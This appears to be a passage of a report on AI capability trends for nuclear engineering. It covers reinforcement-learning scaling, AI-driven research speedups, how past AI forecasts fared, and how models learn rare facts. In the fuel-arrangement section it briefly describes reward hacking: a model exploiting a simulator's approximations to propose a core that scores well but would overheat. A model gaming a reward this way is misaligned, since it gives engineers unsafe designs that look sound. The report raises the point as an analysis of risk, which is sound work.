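After pretraining, developers give the model problems, reward good answers and adjust the model so that it produces more of them. This can raise scores a lot without changing the loss. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
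| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart and have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scored below o1 and o3.

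The case for a slowdown is that such a large gain can happen only once. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power used to train a model. The developer can increase that amount tenfold while using only 9% more computing power overall. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the computing power, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's whole computing budget.

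Microsoft AI (2026) designed its reinforcement learning for "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, which means that each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount to the score. It is encouraging that the gains continue, but a steady rise in scores needs exponentially more training, which makes the problem more serious.

So far, other improvements have made up for any slowdown of this kind. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving again. Developers can also shift effort between stages. Kaplan warns that if the industry agreed to limit pretraining, companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they would presumably respond to a natural limit in the same way.

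### Computation spent while answering

Models also score higher when they reason at length, try several approaches and check their work. The cost grows with every attempt, so some of the rise in scores could come from spending more on each answer. That part of the rise would stop once the answers became too expensive.

METR (2026) found that AI agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because the returns to spending fell faster for agents. On a long engineering study, for example, paying for ten times as much computation might help less than paying for more of an engineer's time. The comparison is based on research tests from 2024 and 2025, and METR expects the pattern to stop holding eventually.

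One way to test whether higher spending explains the trend is to compare how fast costs and task lengths double. If costs double faster, companies are paying more and more for each hour of human work that a model replaces. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* concludes that higher spending probably does not explain most of the recent gains.

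Cost may still delay the benefits for a power plant. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users have. That figure is loose, but a utility might well have to wait for prices to fall before it could afford what an AI company demonstrated in 2027.

### AI's help with its own development

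AI can speed up progress by writing code, running experiments and suggesting better training methods. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

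METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Some employees gave higher estimates. Infobae reports that in informal polls, some said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a note that this implies individual researchers have become more than twice as productive.

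Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking METR's conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the redactions removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The last two would be the most useful for judging whether growth can continue until 2028. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

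The public evidence of acceleration is weaker for the industry as a whole. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have received the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the late 2025 speedup.

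The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI is the main cause of Anthropic's faster pace, better models will speed up research further. If Anthropic was catching up, the faster pace may continue for a while, but there is no reason to expect it to keep increasing.

Even with unlimited AI researchers, a company would need computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about this limit, though the limit could still become important later. Some training methods also work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to describe a method that barely improves efficiency in a small experiment but makes a very large training run four times as efficient. Researchers could easily overlook such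 a method if they could run only small experiments. Davidson nevertheless expects the effect on AI-driven progress to be small.

Companies might also slow down on purpose. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and not pass them until they can monitor their models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, but the company said in its securities filing that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Without a binding agreement, a deliberate slowdown by 2028 is possible but hard to count on.

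A complete stop by then seems unlikely, since it would require several of these inputs to fail at once. A slowdown is more plausible, but models could still improve a lot. If the general capability index rose at only half its rate since 2024, it would gain about 15 points in two years, almost two thirds of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

### Nuclear tasks with checkable answers

Not all subjects will benefit equally. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and AI can speed up research most easily where experiments give a clear score. Epoch AI suggests that a lack of targeted reinforcement learning may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. Better pretraining should help more widely, including with tasks that have no answer key. If most of the growth over the next two years comes from pretraining, nuclear engineering is less likely to fall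 behind.

Many nuclear tasks do have answers that a computer could check, at least in part:

| Task | Possible automatic check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the heat from a spent fuel assembly | Compare the result with an established program | Errors in the records of how the plant used the fuel |
| Setting up a reactor simulation | Run it and compare the result with a measured experiment | Mistakes that do not affect that experiment |
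| Arranging fuel for the next operating cycle | Simulate the core and score its output and safety margins | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Finding a permitted repair time | Compare it with an answer prepared by a specialist | Unusual combinations of faults |
| Planning a refuelling shutdown | Look for clashes between jobs and add up the duration | Problems that crews discover during the work |
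| Judging whether an ageing pipe is fit for service | Check the individual calculations | Whether the overall judgement is sound |

Arranging fuel may be the best candidate for reinforcement learning. A large pressurised water reactor has nearly 200 fuel assemblies, and their positions affect how long the reactor can run and how evenly it produces heat. A simulator can score any arrangement, so a model could practise on as many as the developer can simulate.

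That could take a lot of computing time. If one simulation takes an hour, checking 10,000 attempts takes 10,000 machine-hours, while a computer can check 10,000 arithmetic answers almost instantly. Developers could use a faster, less accurate simulator, but Kaplan warns that flawed rewards can lead models to chase scores. A model might learn to exploit the simulator's approximations and propose a core that scores well but would overheat in places. Engineers would have to recheck the best arrangements with a more detailed program.

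The judgement about the ageing pipe is much harder to train for in this way. The pipe's wall may last for decades whether or not the engineer's reasoning was sound, so even the outcome is weak evidence of whether the answer was good. Progress on such tasks will depend mainly on better pretraining and on how well skills from other subjects carry over.

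## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Expecting progress to continue until 2028 is a forecast. People have made similar forecasts about language models since at least 2021, and the dates that many of them were made for have now passed.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes to professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their first predictions with the best scores on June 30, 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they had predicted 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, they had predicted 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely, although the platform limited how wide a range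 they could give. Models did somewhat better than predicted at recognising actions in videos and somewhat worse at recognising images altered to fool them.

The miss on MATH depended heavily on the closing date. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, and the result came out the day the question closed. The previous best score was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic if the question had closed a day earlier. The date explains only part of the error, though. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

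Forecasters can learn from such misses. After the first round, Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that both results were near the middle of his expected range, but the Hypermind forecasters underestimated MMLU again.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

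| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate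 about hydrogen. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to optimism about their own fields.

Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers so far. On those, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This supports extrapolating from current trends, but the algorithm did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

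### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey run by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. The participants were unusually bullish, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
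| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

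The FrontierMath questions here are from the main set, which is easier than Tier 4. The forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was around 10% above it, so the errors largely cancelled out.

Forecasts of Cybench scores were wrong partly because some forecasters thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. Others overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they expected companies to train specifically for it.

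Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is about as good as forecasters can hope for, but for revenue only 58% did. People have done much worse on questions about the more distant future. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for 90% ranges on questions such as how AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened.

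The most striking forecasting error in a specialised subject was in virology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants expected a model to match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

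The forecast was only months old when it proved wrong by more than five years, which suggests that the participants misjudged existing models as well as future ones. They probably did not know how well existing models did on a test that was not yet public. Nuclear engineers could easily make the same mistake if they judge language models by a version they tried in 2024.

### Mathematics and the forecasts for 2026

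In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

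Todd put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. At the other extreme, one commentator quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve such a problem in 2025. That forecast also counts as a miss, but it was much closer.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In August 2025, Todd, a panel member, forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median forecast in the earlier survey was 40% by the end of 2025, so a much better forecast was already available when the panel answered.

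The panel was also too cautious about programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that this meant solving five of only 15 problems. The previous four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some model could solve, so the rise in the best score overstates the progress.

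Most of the panel expected the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seems to be on track.

Even very good forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey for 2025, published new forecasts in January 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her forecast for the 50% time horizon in software already looked clearly too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She later decided that this prediction had failed too, although the case proved more ambiguous on closer inspection.

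### Todd's two errors

Todd says these forecasts were too low partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier pace. Todd therefore often chose a number halfway between the forecasts these two rates implied.

Using the midpoint between the older and newer rates is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and by itself it would not have caused a large error. On Epoch AI's capability index, the midpoint is 11.9 points a year. A forecaster who used it from August 2025 to the end of 2026 would have been about five points below the faster trend, or roughly four months behind it.

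The other error was to think about progress in percentage points. Todd now points out that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This is roughly true in log-odds, where going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, going from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81, and going from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20.

If a score has just risen from 10% to 20% in one year, adding ten points a year gives 40% after two more years, while adding the same increase in log-odds each year gives 56%. The doubling rule works only for low scores, since a score above 50% cannot double.

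Extrapolating the previous year's progress would not have predicted the jump on FrontierMath, even on the right scale. Starting from o3's 24% in December 2024, the trend in log-odds up to the end of 2025 would have given about 55% by September 2026. Epoch AI measured o3 lower, at 18.7%, and starting from there would have given about 61%. The actual score was 94%, which required progress four or five times as fast as in 2025. Todd admits giving too little weight to further acceleration, which probably mattered more here than either of the two main errors.

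Todd reports correcting both errors by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since then. Most of those later forecasts have been tested against events for less than a year.

### Forecasts that promised too much

In January 2025, "Humanity's Last Exam" described it as plausible that models would exceed 50% on its benchmark by the end of the year. The best score in December was 41.0%, and models passed 50% between February and June 2026. The suggestion was too optimistic by two to six months, though "plausible" is too vague to score as a forecast. A commentator who predicted 75% by the end of 2025 was much further off.

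*2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 public predictions about 2025. Nine were too optimistic about AI, one was too pessimistic, and one was partly right. The only fully correct one came from the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks.

Several of the failed predictions came from company leaders. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The review judges Amodei's prediction false "in the relevant sense" because it does not consider lines of code a good measure, so a more generous judge could disagree.

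Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic overall, and that events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Their broader forecasts have been less accurate. In 2023, Amodei expected something like human-level general intelligence in two to three years, and about 20 months later the estimate was still two to three years.

One of Anthropic's forecasts can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including engineering. Models arguably meet that description in mathematics, but they have had no comparable series of results in engineering.

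*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. At 75%, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months, which is a small error for such an ambitious forecast.

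Older promises about entire jobs were much less accurate. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk said Tesla's cars would be able to drive themselves fully within about a year. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, but it has had to introduce them city by city.

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this forecast as a miss. Programs became very good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, so a forecast about reading scans alone might have come true. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

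### Jobs, growth and revenue

Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed were right not to expect large effects on employment or GDP by now. Todd himself wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, went further in a 2021 essay, predicting that AI would not increase GDP in 2026. Collier (2026) reviews that essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo correctly expected AI assistants to become important in 2026, and even underestimated how many people would use chatbots, but he expected companies to build new chip factories much faster than they did.

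The correct forecasts about jobs and growth are little evidence of the forecasters' skill, because they were mostly forecasts of no change. An economy is large and slow to adjust, so a forecast of no change is usually right over two years. These forecasts also don't show whether the same people would notice in time if the effects began to grow.

Revenue forecasts were generally too low, even among optimists. Besides the 2025 survey's underestimate, superforecasters on the institute's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would have an annual revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd may have overshot with a forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies by the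 end of 2026. The institute's panel also underestimated the use of AI at work. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

### Whether the pattern is real

A common summary of this record is that people underestimate AI's abilities but not its practical effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that those who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, but that the predicted transformation of the world has not happened yet. Some of this pattern comes from how people choose and score forecasts.

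A benchmark's best score cannot fall, and most of the scores in these surveys started low. When the Hypermind forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the best score was already 6.9%, so their forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. The largest misses in percentage points will therefore nearly always be underestimates.

Log-odds reduce this distortion. In the 2025 survey, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 7 points too high and the one for OSWorld was almost 13 points too low, but in log-odds the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.57. On the same scale, the Cybench forecast was too low by 1.03 and the FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. The forecasts were too low on average, but by far less than one would expect from the 2021 result on MATH.

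Forecasts from 2025 about mathematics, programming and time horizons were all too low, at least partly because progress sped up and stayed fast. These misses are therefore closer to one mistake than to several independent ones.

Who makes the forecasts also matters. In tournaments, everyone answers the same questions, including people with no strong opinion. Collections of public statements favour bold claims, and *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so readers can't use it to work out how often predictions fail. One entry is Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, when it actually took 39.

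Two broader records show less bias. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions about right overall. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, made 69 between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. The failures were more often wrong about timing than about direction. Predictions about research and AI companies' products did better than those about investment, hardware or international politics.

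The best evidence that the pattern is partly real comes from biology, where forecasters predicted both when language models would succeed on a knowledge test and how a practical trial would turn out. In 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Half had only internet access, and the others could also use the language models of the time. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

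The median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did. In the group without them, forecasters expected 12% to succeed and 6.6% did. The groups were about the same size, and these percentages amount to four people with language models and five without, so the trial showed no sign that the models helped. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with models, while the superforecasters' median was 16%.

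Forecasters expected the 2025 models' result on a virology test at least five years later than it came, and they greatly overestimated how much those models would help in the laboratory. They also overestimated how well novices would do without language models, which accounts for part of the second error. The trial can't show how much the models would have helped experienced staff, or what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. But the two results show that a model can score high on questions about laboratory work without measurably helping beginners do it.

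There is a similar gap in software. Naam finds that models' work inside OpenAI and Google falls short of both the *AI 2027* forecast and METR's trend, and attributes this partly to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks.

Forecasts of language models' practical effects have erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated revenue and use at work, but were too optimistic when success depended on inexperienced people doing physical work or on companies building new plants. For nuclear energy, this is a reason to expect models to reach a given score on reactor questions earlier than most specialists predict. It is not a reason to expect earlier success at planning a refuelling shutdown, which also depends on crews, spare parts and permission.

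## How models come to know specialised subjects

Training experiments have shown a good deal about which facts a model learns from its training text, and they help explain why it can recall one reactor constant but not another.

### Common facts and rare facts

The best-known early result comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

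People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, so those documents probably caused the correct answers.

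One paper estimates that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions, although its introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. The thousandfold difference shows how unreliable such a long extrapolation is. The link between how often a fact appears in training data and how well models learn it has held up better.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed invented facts in ordinary training text, so they knew how often each one appeared. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances, so going from 10 to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

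Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed invented biographies into web text and trained small models on the result. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and did most of their learning between about 10 and 100 appearances. They then repeated the training with 4-bit arithmetic, which is cheaper but less precise. The models needed about 1.5 times as many appearances to learn a fact, but their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, was only 2% higher. The steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's models during 2026 is therefore weak evidence that those models have learned many more obscure facts about reactors.

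### Room for facts and competition for it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by training them only on invented facts. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and one bit when it appeared 100 times. (One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question.) They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bits each, could store more than the combined contents of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different method and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

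The facts of nuclear engineering would easily fit in a large language model. If the subject consists of a million facts of 50 bits each, a model that stores two bits per parameter would need 25 million parameters to hold them, which is 0.0025% of a model with a trillion parameters.

Models miss nuclear facts because the rest of the training text leaves less room to store them. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven parts of junk text to one part of useful text, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each still appeared 100 times. When they marked the useful text with a special label, storage fell only by a factor of two.

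A model's knowledge of a subject can increase abruptly as the subject's share of the training data grows. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Training reduces a model's average error, and a small model reduces it more by learning common patterns than by learning biographies. Larger models have capacity left over, so they start learning the biographies at a smaller share of the mixture.

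More repetition did not help the small models. In one run of 512 billion tokens, each biography appeared about 3,000 times, or about six times per billion tokens, and a model with 70 million parameters still learned almost nothing. Lu and Zhang's models learned facts that appeared only 10 to 100 times, but within a single billion tokens. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that a fact's frequency relative to the rest of the text matters more than the raw count. If so, a developer who doubles both the nuclear text and everything else gains less than the count suggests.

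Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's results on a specialised subject may therefore be almost useless for predicting a larger model's. For the same reason, Gemma's 52% on the reactor operators' examination is a poor guide to what a frontier model knows. Knowledge of one narrow topic could rise sharply between one model and the next, though scores on a test that covers many topics would rise more smoothly.

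### Larger and better trained models

The simplest way for a gap to close is that developers train a bigger model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

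P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is again the logistic function. The formula explains about 60% of the variation. Its coefficients imply that a model ten times as large could do equally well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as much literature.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 published works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.) According to the formula, a model of DeepSeek's size would score 0.72 on a nuclear topic with 1,000 published works, and a model would need about 11 trillion parameters to score 0.90. Models probably do better on textbook material than these figures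 suggest, because an exact reference is harder to recall than a physical constant that hundreds of documents repeat.

Better training has done little for this kind of recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions ranging from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by about 16 percentage points. But among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. Li's explanation is that better methods can make reasoning more compact but can't compress obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum was founded.

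Li's results may also help explain the flat scores on NuclearQAv2, the test based on a nuclear engineering textbook. GPT-4o scored 65.4% on Li's questions and GPT-5.4 scored 72.3%. That is a gain of 0.32 in log-odds, close to the 0.35 gain between the same models on NuclearQAv2. The comparison covers only two models, but slow learning of facts may explain more of the flatness than the low ceiling does, at least for the factual questions.

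Testing the next larger model, GPT-5.5, on NuclearQAv2 could help to separate these explanations. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on Li's questions, which Li takes as a sign that it is much larger. If it also does clearly better on NuclearQAv2, scores on that test can still rise. If it scores 80% again, label errors become the more likely explanation.

Such comparisons need care because Li gives no credit when a model declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, below the older Opus 4.6 at 75.1%, and Li attributes the gap mostly to more frequent refusals.

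A developer can also improve the training text without enlarging the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, describes how the model's developers compared its answers with and without web search to find out whether a missing fact was absent from the training text or present but not learned. They then made factual web pages a separate part of the training text. Gu and colleagues suggest rewriting facts more compactly, or training on only a sample of them so that each appears more often. Any developer could treat published nuclear reports this way.

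### Recall and reasoning

Some facts that a model seems to lack are stored in its parameters but hard to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it supply the missing words. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did this correctly for 95% to 98% of the facts. But when asked ordinary questions without the passage, and without reasoning first, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

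Kandpal and colleagues had taken failures on rare facts as evidence that models never learned them, but Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had often stored such facts. This fits the Electric Power Research Institute's results, in which models scored lower when they had to write their own answers, since models can often recognise a fact that they cannot produce.

Wikipedia is an easy case, however, because many websites copy it and developers probably give it extra weight. The passages may also have helped the models to guess. On Li's questions, reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and did not help with the most obscure facts. An engineer can reasonably expect reasoning to help a model recall the contents of a standard textbook, but not a figure from one old laboratory report.

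A model can also use reasoning to produce an answer it never stored. Suppose someone asks how much fuel a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat splits in a day. Each fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so the reactor needs about 9.4 × 10¹⁹ fissions a second. A uranium atom weighs about 3.9 × 10⁻²⁵ kilograms, which gives a little over three kilograms a day. The calculation requires only two constants, both of which appear in many documents.

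Engineers chose the pressure at which a particular plant's relief valve opens, and physics only narrows the range, so a model can't derive the exact value by reasoning alone. A model that infers a plausible value may do more harm than one that answers "I don't know".

Models also need enough examples to learn a method of calculation. Gu and colleagues trained models to calculate the slope of a line and found the same kind of threshold as with facts. A model may therefore be excellent at general physics and still mishandle a method that only reactor engineers use.

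### Retrieval

Giving the model the right document almost entirely avoids the problem of rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the paragraph that contained the answer, even their fairly weak models no longer did worse on questions about rare facts. In practice, a search program has to find that paragraph first.

Radiology is a useful test because it is also a specialised subject with its own reference works. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) reports results for 25 models on 104 questions. By a deliberately strict standard, the search found fully relevant text for only 48 of the questions. On those 48, retrieval raised average accuracy from 68% to 81%. Across all 104, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, which implies a gain of only about four points on the other 56. Even when given fully relevant text, the models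 got almost a fifth of the questions wrong, though newer models probably search and read better.

Drawings in nuclear documents pose a further problem. In the operators' examination study, Hwang and colleagues gave Gemma the text of the handbooks but not their figures. With one method of dividing the handbooks, retrieval raised accuracy by 15 points on text-only questions but lowered it by almost nine on questions with diagrams. Only 136 questions had diagrams, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

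Texas A&M Engineering describes a retrieval system called RADIANT-LLM, which the doctoral student Zavier Ndum built for nuclear engineers. It searches files on the user's own computer, sorts out superseded versions and gives the source and page number for its answers. Ndum prefers retrieval to fine-tuning because the tool has to stay up to date. When a plant changes an operating limit, someone can replace one file in minutes, whereas further training might leave the old limit somewhere in the model.

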